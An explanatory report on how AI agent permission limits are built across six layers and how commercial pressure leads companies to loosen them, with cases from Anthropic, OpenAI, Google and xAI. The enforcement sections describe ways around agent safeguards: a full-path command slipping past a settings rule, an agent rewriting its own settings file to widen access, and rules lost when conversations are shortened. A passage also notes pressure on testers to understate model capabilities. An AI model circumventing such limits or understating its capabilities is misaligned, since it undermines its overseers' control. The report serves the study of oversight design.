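# Architectural and configurable limits on AI agent permissions under commercial pressure

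## Where an AI agent's limits are set and who can change them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. A coding agent might edit and test software on a programmer's computer, while an office agent might read a company's documents and draft its email. Since these actions involve real files and accounts, the companies that build and use agents restrict what they can do, for example by blocking access to certain folders or requiring a person's approval before the agent publishes anything.

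A restriction on an AI agent can sit in any of six layers: the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the software around the model, the interfaces of outside services, the settings, the standing instructions that the model reads, and the written policies and contracts of the companies involved. Some restrictions stop an agent far more reliably than others. They also differ in how long they last once a customer, a competitor or a revenue target gives somebody a reason to loosen them, and a restriction that stops an agent reliably may not last long under that pressure.

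### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding or the "harness", turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffolding takes the user's request, adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffolding runs it, appends the output to the text and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

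Most agent limits apply after the model requests an action and before that action is carried out. Training and instructions can make a model less likely to request a file upload, for example. If it does request one, the scaffolding can refuse to run it or ask the user first, the operating system can block the connection, and the receiving service can reject the upload. Anthropic, which develops a rival coding agent called Claude Code, makes the same distinction in its guide to permissions. It explains that the software, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do without changing what the software allows.

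Developers now do much of their work on the software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) traces how developers moved capabilities out of the weights, first into the text that the model reads and then into the harness. The review argues that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changing a model's surroundings without changing the model. The code that enforces most limits is therefore also code that developers have frequent reasons to rewrite.

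### The six layers

The table gives the usual arrangement at each layer. Products vary, and the same person may hold more than one of the roles.

| Layer | What a limit there consists of | Who can change it | What the change requires | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A learned tendency to refuse or avoid certain actions | The model's developer; anyone else with the means to train the model further | More training, then testing | Outsiders, only through changed behaviour or an announcement |
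| Scaffolding, including the sandbox | Code that checks tool requests; an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach | The agent's developer; users and administrators, where the barrier has a switch | A new software release, or one edited setting | Readers of release notes or public code |
| Tool interface | The operations that an outside service lets the agent perform, and the credentials that unlock them | The outside service; the customer's administrator for that service | A change in the service's software or controls, or new credentials | The service's administrators; users, when a call fails |
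| Settings | Rules that allow an action, block it or require approval | The user, or the customer's administrator where the administrator has locked the value | Editing a file or a page in a console | Users who look up the current rules or receive a notice |
| System prompt | Standing text instructions that the model receives before the user's request | The developer or the customer's administrator; in some products the user | Editing a text | Often only the person who edits it |
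| Written policy and contract | A statement of how people will build, configure or use the agent | The company that issued the policy; both parties to a negotiated contract | A decision by management, or the other party's consent | Readers of the policy; the other party |

### One rule in six places

Take a rule that many companies would want: this agent may not send company files outside the company.

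The rule can only be a general caution if it is trained into the model's weights. One model serves many customers, so its developer can train it to hesitate over confidential material but not to know which addresses belong to which company. A customer who only rents access to the model cannot change that caution, but someone who can train the model further can. Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use in *Beyond Training* and concluded that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) removes the enforcement controls inside the model, though controls on the platform around it can persist.

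In the scaffolding, the developer or customer can run the agent's commands in a sandbox that connects only to the company's own servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with open network access could leak any sensitive file it can read. Blocking the network isn't enough, because an agent with unrestricted access to the file system could easily escape the sandbox and regain the connection. Even a sandbox that restricts both may not cover all of the agent's tools. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs, but Anthropic lists the built-in file and web tools among the things that run outside it. Similarly, Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside services through a common standard,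 have to enforce their own guardrails.

The tool interface can close part of that gap. If the agent reaches company documents through Google Drive, the company's Google administrator can turn off external sharing or limit it to certain domains, as Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization* explains. Google's servers then reject a prohibited share even if the model requests it and the scaffolding allows it. The administrator can reverse the choice on the same page. In a November 2023 version of the instructions, Google warned that a change could take up to 24 hours, during which the old and new settings might each be enforced intermittently. The restriction covers only Drive, so an agent that can also send email might attach a downloaded copy of a document to a message.

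An administrator can easily write a rule in the settings that blocks the commands an agent would use for uploading, but such a rule can easily miss other forms of the same command. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives the example of curl, a common program for transferring data. A rule against curl matches the command as the model normally writes it, but not when the command uses the program's full path on the disk. Anthropic therefore does not regard such a rule as a security boundary and points administrators to the sandbox.

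A classifier, a separate model that judges whether to allow a request or action, can cover more cases. According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocks the agent from sending sensitive data to external endpoints by default. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* includes a sample policy for the equivalent reviewer in Codex. Under that policy, the reviewer should treat uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk and deny actions that expose private source code to untrusted destinations.

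Both companies let a customer's administrator lock such settings. OpenAI separates "requirements", which users cannot override, from "managed defaults", which users can change during a session. New requirements apply to the affected users as soon as an administrator saves them. With Anthropic's Claude Code, only people with the Owner or Primary Owner role in the customer's organisation can edit the central settings. Each copy of Claude Code picks up changes when it next starts or at an hourly check. Users see an approval dialog for certain changes, such as those that would run commands on their machines.

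Locked limits may not take effect if the program cannot retrieve them. If Codex cannot fetch the requirements and has no valid stored copy, it runs without them. By default, Claude Code also runs without central settings on a machine that has never received them. The administrator can make it refuse to start in that case, and Anthropic can impose the same condition itself.

The rule about company files is one sentence in the system prompt. According to Bolin, OpenAI's models give system messages the highest priority, followed by the developer's messages, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. This order affects how much weight the model gives the sentence, but the rule still depends on the model complying. Users can also change some high-priority text. OpenAI's server supplies the system message, but Codex takes its base instructions from the user's machine, where a line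 in the configuration file can replace them. In a guide for Claude administrators, Anthropic states that members do not see the organisation's instructions in their applications and that a change takes effect from each member's next message. An administrator could therefore delete the rule about company files without staff seeing any sign of the change in their applications.

A rule typed into the conversation is even more fragile. Claude Code's classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block a matching action, but it finds the rule by rereading the conversation, and the software shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version omits the message, the classifier can no longer find the rule. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for a hard guarantee.

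The sixth version is a written rule, either a company policy that forbids staff to let an agent send files outside or a contract that obliges a supplier to prevent it. Neither document is part of the agent's loop, so neither blocks or slows an upload that breaches it. Both work through the people who configure the other five layers, and through the consequences for those people or the supplier after a breach.

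### Architectural and configurable limits

An architectural limit is one that people can change only by rewriting code, rebuilding infrastructure or retraining a model. A configurable limit is one they can change by editing a setting or text. These are the ends of a scale, and many limits combine the two.

In both Claude Code and Codex, a few words of text control a sandbox that took substantial engineering to build. The operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox, which makes it about as architectural as a limit on a personal computer can be. Yet it is off by default, and a user turns it on with a short command. Once it is on, the model may respond to a blocked command by asking to run it again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person approves the retry, a classifier judges it, or it goes ahead without a check. To prevent such retries, an administrator or user has to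 select what Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode. Codex is stricter about network access by default, since its default sandbox keeps the network off. According to OpenAI, one line in the configuration file turns it on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a further setting that determines whether the agent may connect anywhere or only to destinations that a policy allows.

Sometimes the agent can edit those words. Anthropic warns that if a user turns off the file restrictions in Claude Code's sandbox and lets commands run without approval, a command inside the sandbox can rewrite the program's settings file and widen its access on the next run. Anthropic has used code to prevent one way this could happen. Settings stored inside a project cannot turn off the file restrictions, so a programmer keeps them when opening a project downloaded from someone else.

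Limits set in code can be easier to change than they look from outside. Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total, and Anthropic gives users no way to alter either number. The numbers are therefore architectural for users, but the developer can change them in the next release, and one engineer can do it alone if nobody else has to approve the edit. Version 2.1.260 narrowed a different limit, strict sandbox mode, which used to cover both the commands that users type themselves and those that the model runs. It now leaves out the users' own commands, except in certain kinds of session. The change gave the agent no new freedom, but it narrowed a restriction on customers' machines without any customer editing a setting.

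How fixed a limit is depends on who is trying to change it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It distinguishes policies that a product applies to everybody from policies that each user can set, and it found that users could not change some choices that companies had made. The Claude chatbot offered a setting called "Needs approval", under which another model sometimes approved an action without telling the user. Users could stop this only by revoking access to the tool. In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, a user who had granted access to a folder could not withdraw it from that session. A setting that users cannot change can therefore preserve an agent's access as well as restrict it.

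A limit is more architectural when changing it takes more work or needs more people to agree. The number of people can matter more than the amount of work. For example, a setting that two departments must both approve may outlast a coded rule that one engineer maintains alone.

### Enforcement strength and durability

Enforcement strength is how reliably a limit stops the agent while the limit is in place. Durability is how long the limit stays in place when the people able to remove it have reasons to do so. Discussions of agent security mostly concern enforcement strength. Michael and Roesner sort permission systems by how they detect violations, starting with systems that rely on the agent's best efforts, followed by those in which a second AI model makes the judgement. Twelve of the 21 proposals they surveyed use fixed code or a decision by the user instead of AI judgement. Fixed code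 has an advantage over a model that an attacker might persuade, because it gives the same answer every time, but that consistency doesn't show how long the owner will keep the code.

While the Google Drive restriction is on, Google's servers reject the prohibited shares, but the restriction may be easy to remove. If a large client wants to work in shared folders, the administrator can switch it off in an afternoon. Caution trained into the model's weights may fail on an unusual request, though a customer who finds it irritating cannot remove it. A contract does not stop an upload as it happens, but it can bind a company for years.

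Ansari, writing about government regulation, draws a related distinction by asking which party might defeat each control: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the end user or somebody who fine-tunes it. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial products, but only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. All but one of the permission-system proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed also assume that the agent's provider is benign, and most are meant to contain an agent that has made a mistake or followed instructions planted by an attacker. A design that guards against attackers may not stop a company from loosening its own rule to meet a sales target, because the company is neither malicious nor mistaken.

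Loosening a limit also draws less attention than tightening one. When an administrator blocks external sharing, somebody's task fails and that person complains. Allowing it again lets the file go out and satisfies the employee who asked for it, so nothing may prompt an objection unless the change triggers a notice or somebody reviews the settings.

Commercial pressure here means reasons to loosen a limit that come from customers, revenue, rivals or large contracts. A rollback is any change that removes a limit, narrows it, adds exceptions to it or switches it off by default. The questions for each of the six layers are how much work a rollback takes, who must agree to it, and what the people who can change the limit have done under commercial pressure in the cases on record. These questions concern the limit's durability. Enforcement strength is a separate matter, since a durable limit is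 of little use if the agent can get around it.

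## How commercial pressure removes a limit

A company can adopt a limit sincerely, learn nothing new about the risks, and still have good reason to drop it a year later. Economists and political scientists explained why long before AI agents existed, mostly by studying governments and negotiations. Their work also suggests what can make a promise last.

### Why a sincere promise lapses

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always makes the best choice for the moment can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never pay for flood protection there, they would stay away. But once the houses are built, protecting them is the best choice left, so the government builds dams. People foresee this and build the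 houses, so the government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

In the two-period version of the argument, a policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and all four determine the outcome S. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. By the second period x₁ is in the past, and a policymaker who chooses afresh ignores this term:

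(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The term measures how the expected second policy changes people's first decisions, and how much those decisions matter to the outcome. Choosing the second policy afresh gives the best result only if the term is zero, for example because nobody looks ahead. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It doesn't require a foolish or short-sighted policymaker. Kydland had already found it in a market with one dominant firm.

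An AI company faces a similar temptation. Before a launch, promising a strict limit helps persuade customers to connect their files and accounts to an agent. Once they have built their work around the agent, the company has already gained much of the promise's benefit, and loosening the limit could bring in new revenue. The theory predicts that companies will loosen some limits after people have come to rely on them, even if the risks have not changed. If customers expect this, they will trust the promise less from the start, and a company that means to keep its word will struggle to convince them.

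However, a company that will need its customers' trust for its next product has a reason to keep its promises about the current one. Governments keep patents for a similar reason. The public would gain from free copying once an invention exists, but governments also want future inventions.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell time inconsistency from an honest change of mind. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that circumstances had changed: its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks how far the company had benefited from promises it later changed. Both accounts could be true,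 and a company that only wanted to escape a promise would also cite new facts.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to choose simple rules, so that everybody can see when a policymaker departs from them, and to make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years. A much shorter delay could protect a limit on an agent, because a customer who needs the limit gone by the end of the quarter gains little from a change that takes effect in six months.

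### Giving up the power to agree

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would go higher, so the buyer's refusal isn't convincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth. The seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

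The same reasoning applies when a large customer asks an AI company to drop an approval step. The customer has a reason to keep asking if the account manager can switch the step off, but the account manager can concede less if removing it would take months of engineering. Schelling gives the example of trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The signs are necessary because a robber who doesn't know this may still threaten the driver. An architectural limit likewise strengthens a company's negotiating position only if the customer knows how hard the limit is to change.

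Schelling was more doubtful about contracts. In the house example, the seller could offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. A contract changes who must be persuaded, and it offers more protection if that person is hard to reach or has no reason to give way. A limit that an AI company has promised to one business partner may last only until a larger customer makes it worth buying the partner's consent to remove it. Buying consent would be much more expensive if the company had made the same promise separately to hundreds of customers, unless the contracts let it change the terms on its own.

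Reputation can also hold a company to a promise, but only if outsiders can observe both the promise and what the company later does. Schelling adds that negotiators find it easier to defend a position based on a principle than one based on an arbitrary number. A rule that an agent never spends money without a person's approval should therefore be easier to defend than a $500 threshold, since a customer can always ask what harm $600 would do.

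Two things weaken the comparison. First, a software developer can almost always undo its own work, so its limits are rarely irreversible commitments like Schelling's. They are closer to the jewellery shop window he borrowed from the journalist Walter Lippmann, which anyone can break, but not without an uproar. Second, the house buyer and seller can deal only with each other, whereas an AI company's customer can go to a rival. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes such a case from early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

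Rivals also make it harder for a firm to keep a limit in place. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which firms may prefer a slower and safer race, but competition makes it difficult for any of them to slow down alone. The risk increases with the number of firms.

### Who has to agree

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Policy change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart. It also becomes harder as the members of each group agree more closely among themselves, since a proposal is then less likely to win over part of the group.

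Requiring more signatures to remove a limit does not always protect it better. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that an extra veto player adds nothing if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones, because any change that satisfies them will satisfy it too. If a company requires approval from the heads of sales, product and finance, and all three are judged on revenue, it has little more protection than one signature would give. A security chief with different aims and a real power to refuse would add more.

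According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's revised policy requires two approvals in some cases where the company justifies going ahead by comparing its own risk with that of its competitors. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report that sets out the company's reasoning. By Tsebelis's reasoning, the trust's approval adds protection only where the trust wants something that the board does not.

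People can also get around a veto. When French President Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances, the right-wing majority in parliament introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. Similarly, a product team that cannot get approval to weaken a safety setting might offer the weaker setting in a new mode or a separate product, if the approval rule does not cover those.

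A veto protects whatever happens when nobody reaches an agreement. This is usually the status quo, but Tsebelis (2002) notes in *Veto Players* that "default outcome" is the more exact term. An AI limit that exists as a setting stays in place until somebody edits it, so someone with a veto can keep it by refusing to agree to a change. But a company that trains a new model or rewrites a policy may start from a fresh draft. The limit then survives only if somebody adds it, and someone with a veto who dislikes it can keep it out.

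For Tsebelis, whether stability is good or bad depends on what one thinks of the status quo. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the prevailing view that systems with more veto players are better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting. The approvals that protect a useful limit will also delay correcting a mistaken one.

### An illustrative model of survival

A simple model brings these ideas together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any company behaves.

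Suppose that a company reviews a limit from time to time. A review is any occasion when somebody who can remove the limit considers doing so, whether at a planning meeting or after a customer's complaint. Removing the limit would bring a gain that varies between reviews. It would also have a downside, c, which includes the engineering work, the effort of getting approvals and any damage to the company's reputation. The company removes the limit if the gain is greater than c.

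Let F(c) be the probability that the gain at a given review is no greater than c. The limit then survives one review with probability F(c). If the reviews are independent of each other, it survives n of them with probability:

F(c)ⁿ

| Reviews in a year | Chance of removal at each review | Chance that the limit survives the year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | About 7% |
| 12 | 5% | About 54% |
| 4 | 20% | About 41% |
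| 4 | 5% | About 81% |

A limit that would probably survive any single monthly review can still have little chance of lasting a year. Even with a 5% chance of removal each month, only about 16% of limits would last three years.

A layer can protect a limit by making it more expensive to change or by making reviews less frequent. Retraining a model costs far more than editing a line of text, so a given request is less likely to justify it. A fixed-term contract may be discussed only at renewal, while a blocked task can prompt an administrator to reconsider a setting on any working day. In the table, reviewing quarterly instead of monthly has the same effect as cutting the monthly chance of removal from 20% to about 7%.

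The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, which leaves out some of what Tsebelis describes. A security chief with a real veto can block the removal of a limit even when removing it would be very profitable for the company as a whole. The model can represent that veto only as a very high cost.

### When reviews are not independent

The formula assumes that each review is independent, but a customer who wants a limit removed in March will often still want it removed in April. Suppose that half of a company's limits face no pressure and the other half face a 40% chance of removal each month. The average chance at the first review is 20%, as in the first row of the table, but about half of the limits survive the year, compared with 7% under the formula. Nearly all of the survivors are limits that nobody wanted to remove. A limit's age is therefore weak evidence of its durability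 unless somebody with the power to remove it had a reason to try.

Lasting pressure also reduces the benefit of less frequent reviews. If requests pile up between quarterly reviews, each review has to deal with three months of them. If each month's requests have a 20% chance of getting the limit removed, the chance of removal at a quarterly review rises to about 49%, and the limit's chance of surviving the year falls back to 7%. Less frequent reviews help against pressure that fades before the next review, such as a sales target that expires. To withstand a persistent demand, the limit must cost more to change than the gain on offer.

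Pressure can also grow. If the monthly chance of removal is 5% for six months and then rises to 20%, the limit has about a 19% chance of surviving the year, compared with 54% if the monthly chance had stayed at 5%. A rival's decision could cause such a rise. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The first company to drop a limit may suffer most of the damage to its reputation, and those that follow may suffer less.

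### The forms a rollback takes

The model counts a limit as either present or gone. In practice a limit can lose its force in several ways, some of which leave its wording untouched:

- The company deletes the limit, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable.
- It makes an exception for one customer. Anthropic, for example, considers requests for exemption from the classifiers that screen for weapons-related content.
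- It changes the default. Under its revised policy, Anthropic starts from weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started from stronger ones.
- It adds an off switch, as Anthropic did for approval requests with Claude Code's auto mode.
- It reads the limit more narrowly. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that its honesty threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.
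- Users find a workaround, such as the full path that gets a command past a Claude Code rule.
- The company leaves the limit out of the next version, as Anthropic did without explanation when it dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its policy.

These forms differ in how much attention they attract. Readers can easily spot the deletion of a prominent public pledge, but perhaps only the company and the customer know about an exception made for that customer. To find an omission, somebody has to compare two versions of a document. If the company changes a default, it can point out that the stricter option still exists, even if few users select it.

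In his discussion of casuistry, Schelling explained that a negotiator who openly abandons a commitment makes his next one less believable, so he looks for an interpretation under which he never broke the first. The same motive could lead an AI company to interpret a limit more narrowly when it would be embarrassed to delete it.

If a measure makes limits harder to delete but no harder to weaken, the company may therefore weaken them instead. For example, if a board must approve removing a rule but not adding exceptions to it, the rule may stay in the policy while the exceptions multiply. Anyone who counts only deletions will overestimate how long limits last.

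### Commercial reasons to keep a limit

Removing a limit can also lose money. The gain in the model is then negative, and the company has no commercial reason to remove the limit, however cheap removal is. If an agent leaks a customer's files after its developer loosened a safeguard, the developer may face a claim for damages and have to explain the decision. Business customers may also refuse to buy an agent whose limits their own staff can switch off. The locked administrator settings in Claude Code and Codex prevent staff from doing this, and a supplier that removed them could lose those customers.

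Reputation can also give a company a reason to keep a limit. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. In a model described in UChicago News, firms can sometimes benefit from a credible commitment to slower and safer development. If rivals adopt the same limit, a company that drops it may look worse than they do. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of its first version in 2023.

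These incentives favour some limits over others. A business customer will pay for limits that protect its own data but has less reason to pay for limits that protect strangers, such as a cap on how many unsolicited messages its agent can send. The same customer may want tighter control over its staff and fewer refusals from the model. Liability deters a company mainly when the injured person can trace the harm to the agent and bring a claim.

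The App Store episode is also limited as evidence. It followed a very public dispute with the US government, and a few days of downloads are not enough to establish whether new subscribers made up for the lost government business. A company that quietly changes a default setting is unlikely to face a similar public reaction.

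## Written policies and contracts

Written rules leave the clearest public record of rollbacks because anyone can compare two versions of a published document. They also depend heavily on what people do after an agent has acted.

### How a written rule restricts an agent

A usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with a model. A contract may repeat the list, shorten it or add to it for one customer. To enforce either, the supplier has to learn how the customer is using the model, decide that the use breaks the rules, and then warn the customer, suspend the account or end the contract. Policies and contracts therefore work mainly by making customers afraid of losing access.

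Cutting off a customer also costs the supplier money. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A supplier that wants to keep the revenue can leave its rule in place and look less hard for breaches.

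How much a supplier can detect depends on where the model runs. If requests pass through its own servers, it can scan them with classifiers. Anthropic lacked this visibility when the US military used Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for this work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

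A supplier's management can change a published policy on its own, but changing a negotiated contract requires the other party's consent. That party is often the customer who wants a restriction removed, in which case only the supplier's refusal keeps the restriction in place.

A supplier can also give one customer looser terms without changing its public policy. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

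### Three pledges that companies rewrote

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses because of a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI then rewrote the policies without that phrase, but still prohibited harming people and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said that it wanted universal principles that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Because the new policies prohibited certain harms rather than all military use, a military customer could now use the models for paperwork or logistics.

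Google's pledge dated from 2018, when employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the entire list. The revised principles promise human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

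In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its own conduct as a developer. The earlier version required the company to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given level of capability. The revised policy still provides for delay, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios. The commitment therefore weakens as rivals catch up, which is also when a delay would cost Anthropic the most business.

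One of Anthropic's official reasons for the change was that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and Model Republic quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on competitors "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said another reason was that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but the pressure is still a serious argument for the change. If crossing a threshold would be ruinous, the people who run the tests have a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it, and testing could become more lenient while the pledge formally stayed in place.

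The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* also attributes the decision to competition, but describes it as part of a vicious circle in which looser commitments let companies develop AI faster, and faster development gives every company more reason to loosen its commitments again. Kaplan's explanation fits that account, because a company that drops a pledge because its rivals have none gives other companies the same reason to drop theirs.

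### How far the retreat extends

Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the index. The seven outside reviewers graded nine leading developers on 37 indicators, relying largely on public documents and company disclosures, and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+.

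The institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pause commitments, which other people can check against the published policies. The finding covers four competing companies, so it can't show whether each would have weakened its pledge alone.

A company can also keep its wording but release a product despite it, and comparing documents does not reveal such cases. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks them as well, and Model Republic sets out its findings. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording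 was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Google's framework promises a new evaluation when an update materially increases performance. In the same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later said Google had carried out additional ones. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project inferred that the updated mode had been using this newer model all along.

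xAI, which exempted a coding model from its honesty threshold, had the most precise rule of the companies in this record. In August 2025 it said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released the coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. A number makes a breach easy to see, but it did not stop xAI from deciding which models the number applied to.

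The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and its account of Google's case rests partly on inference. Even so, nobody outside the three companies had the authority to settle the question before release. Anthropic could also change its pause commitment on its own. When California passed a law on published safety frameworks, Anthropic complied by writing a separate, less detailed document, so its detailed commitments remained voluntary.

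### Anthropic's two restrictions

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon put much heavier pressure on a written limit, and the resulting lawsuits made much of the negotiation public. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The agreement still had well over a year to run, so its fixed term did not stop the department from challenging the restrictions.

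Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations before its well-known refusal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it refused to drop only the restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. By that reasoning,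 more reliable models would remove much of the case for the weapons restriction but leave the objection to surveillance in place.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that language. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of national security work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

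The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. He also promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition.

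The department had some practical reasons for concern. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its restrictions. A military planner could reasonably object to depending on such a call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

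Other evidence suggests that the department did not see Anthropic as a saboteur. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI said other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and argued that it could protect its red lines better because it did not.

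OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers it can update. It does not install models on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. Engineers with security clearance help the department use the system, and OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

| | Anthropic's arrangement | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in the contract | Uses outside the usage policy's restrictions | "All lawful purposes", with specific clauses on weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions |
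| Who runs the model | The department, its contractors and their cloud providers | OpenAI, in the cloud |
| What the developer can observe | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to verify the red lines, according to OpenAI |
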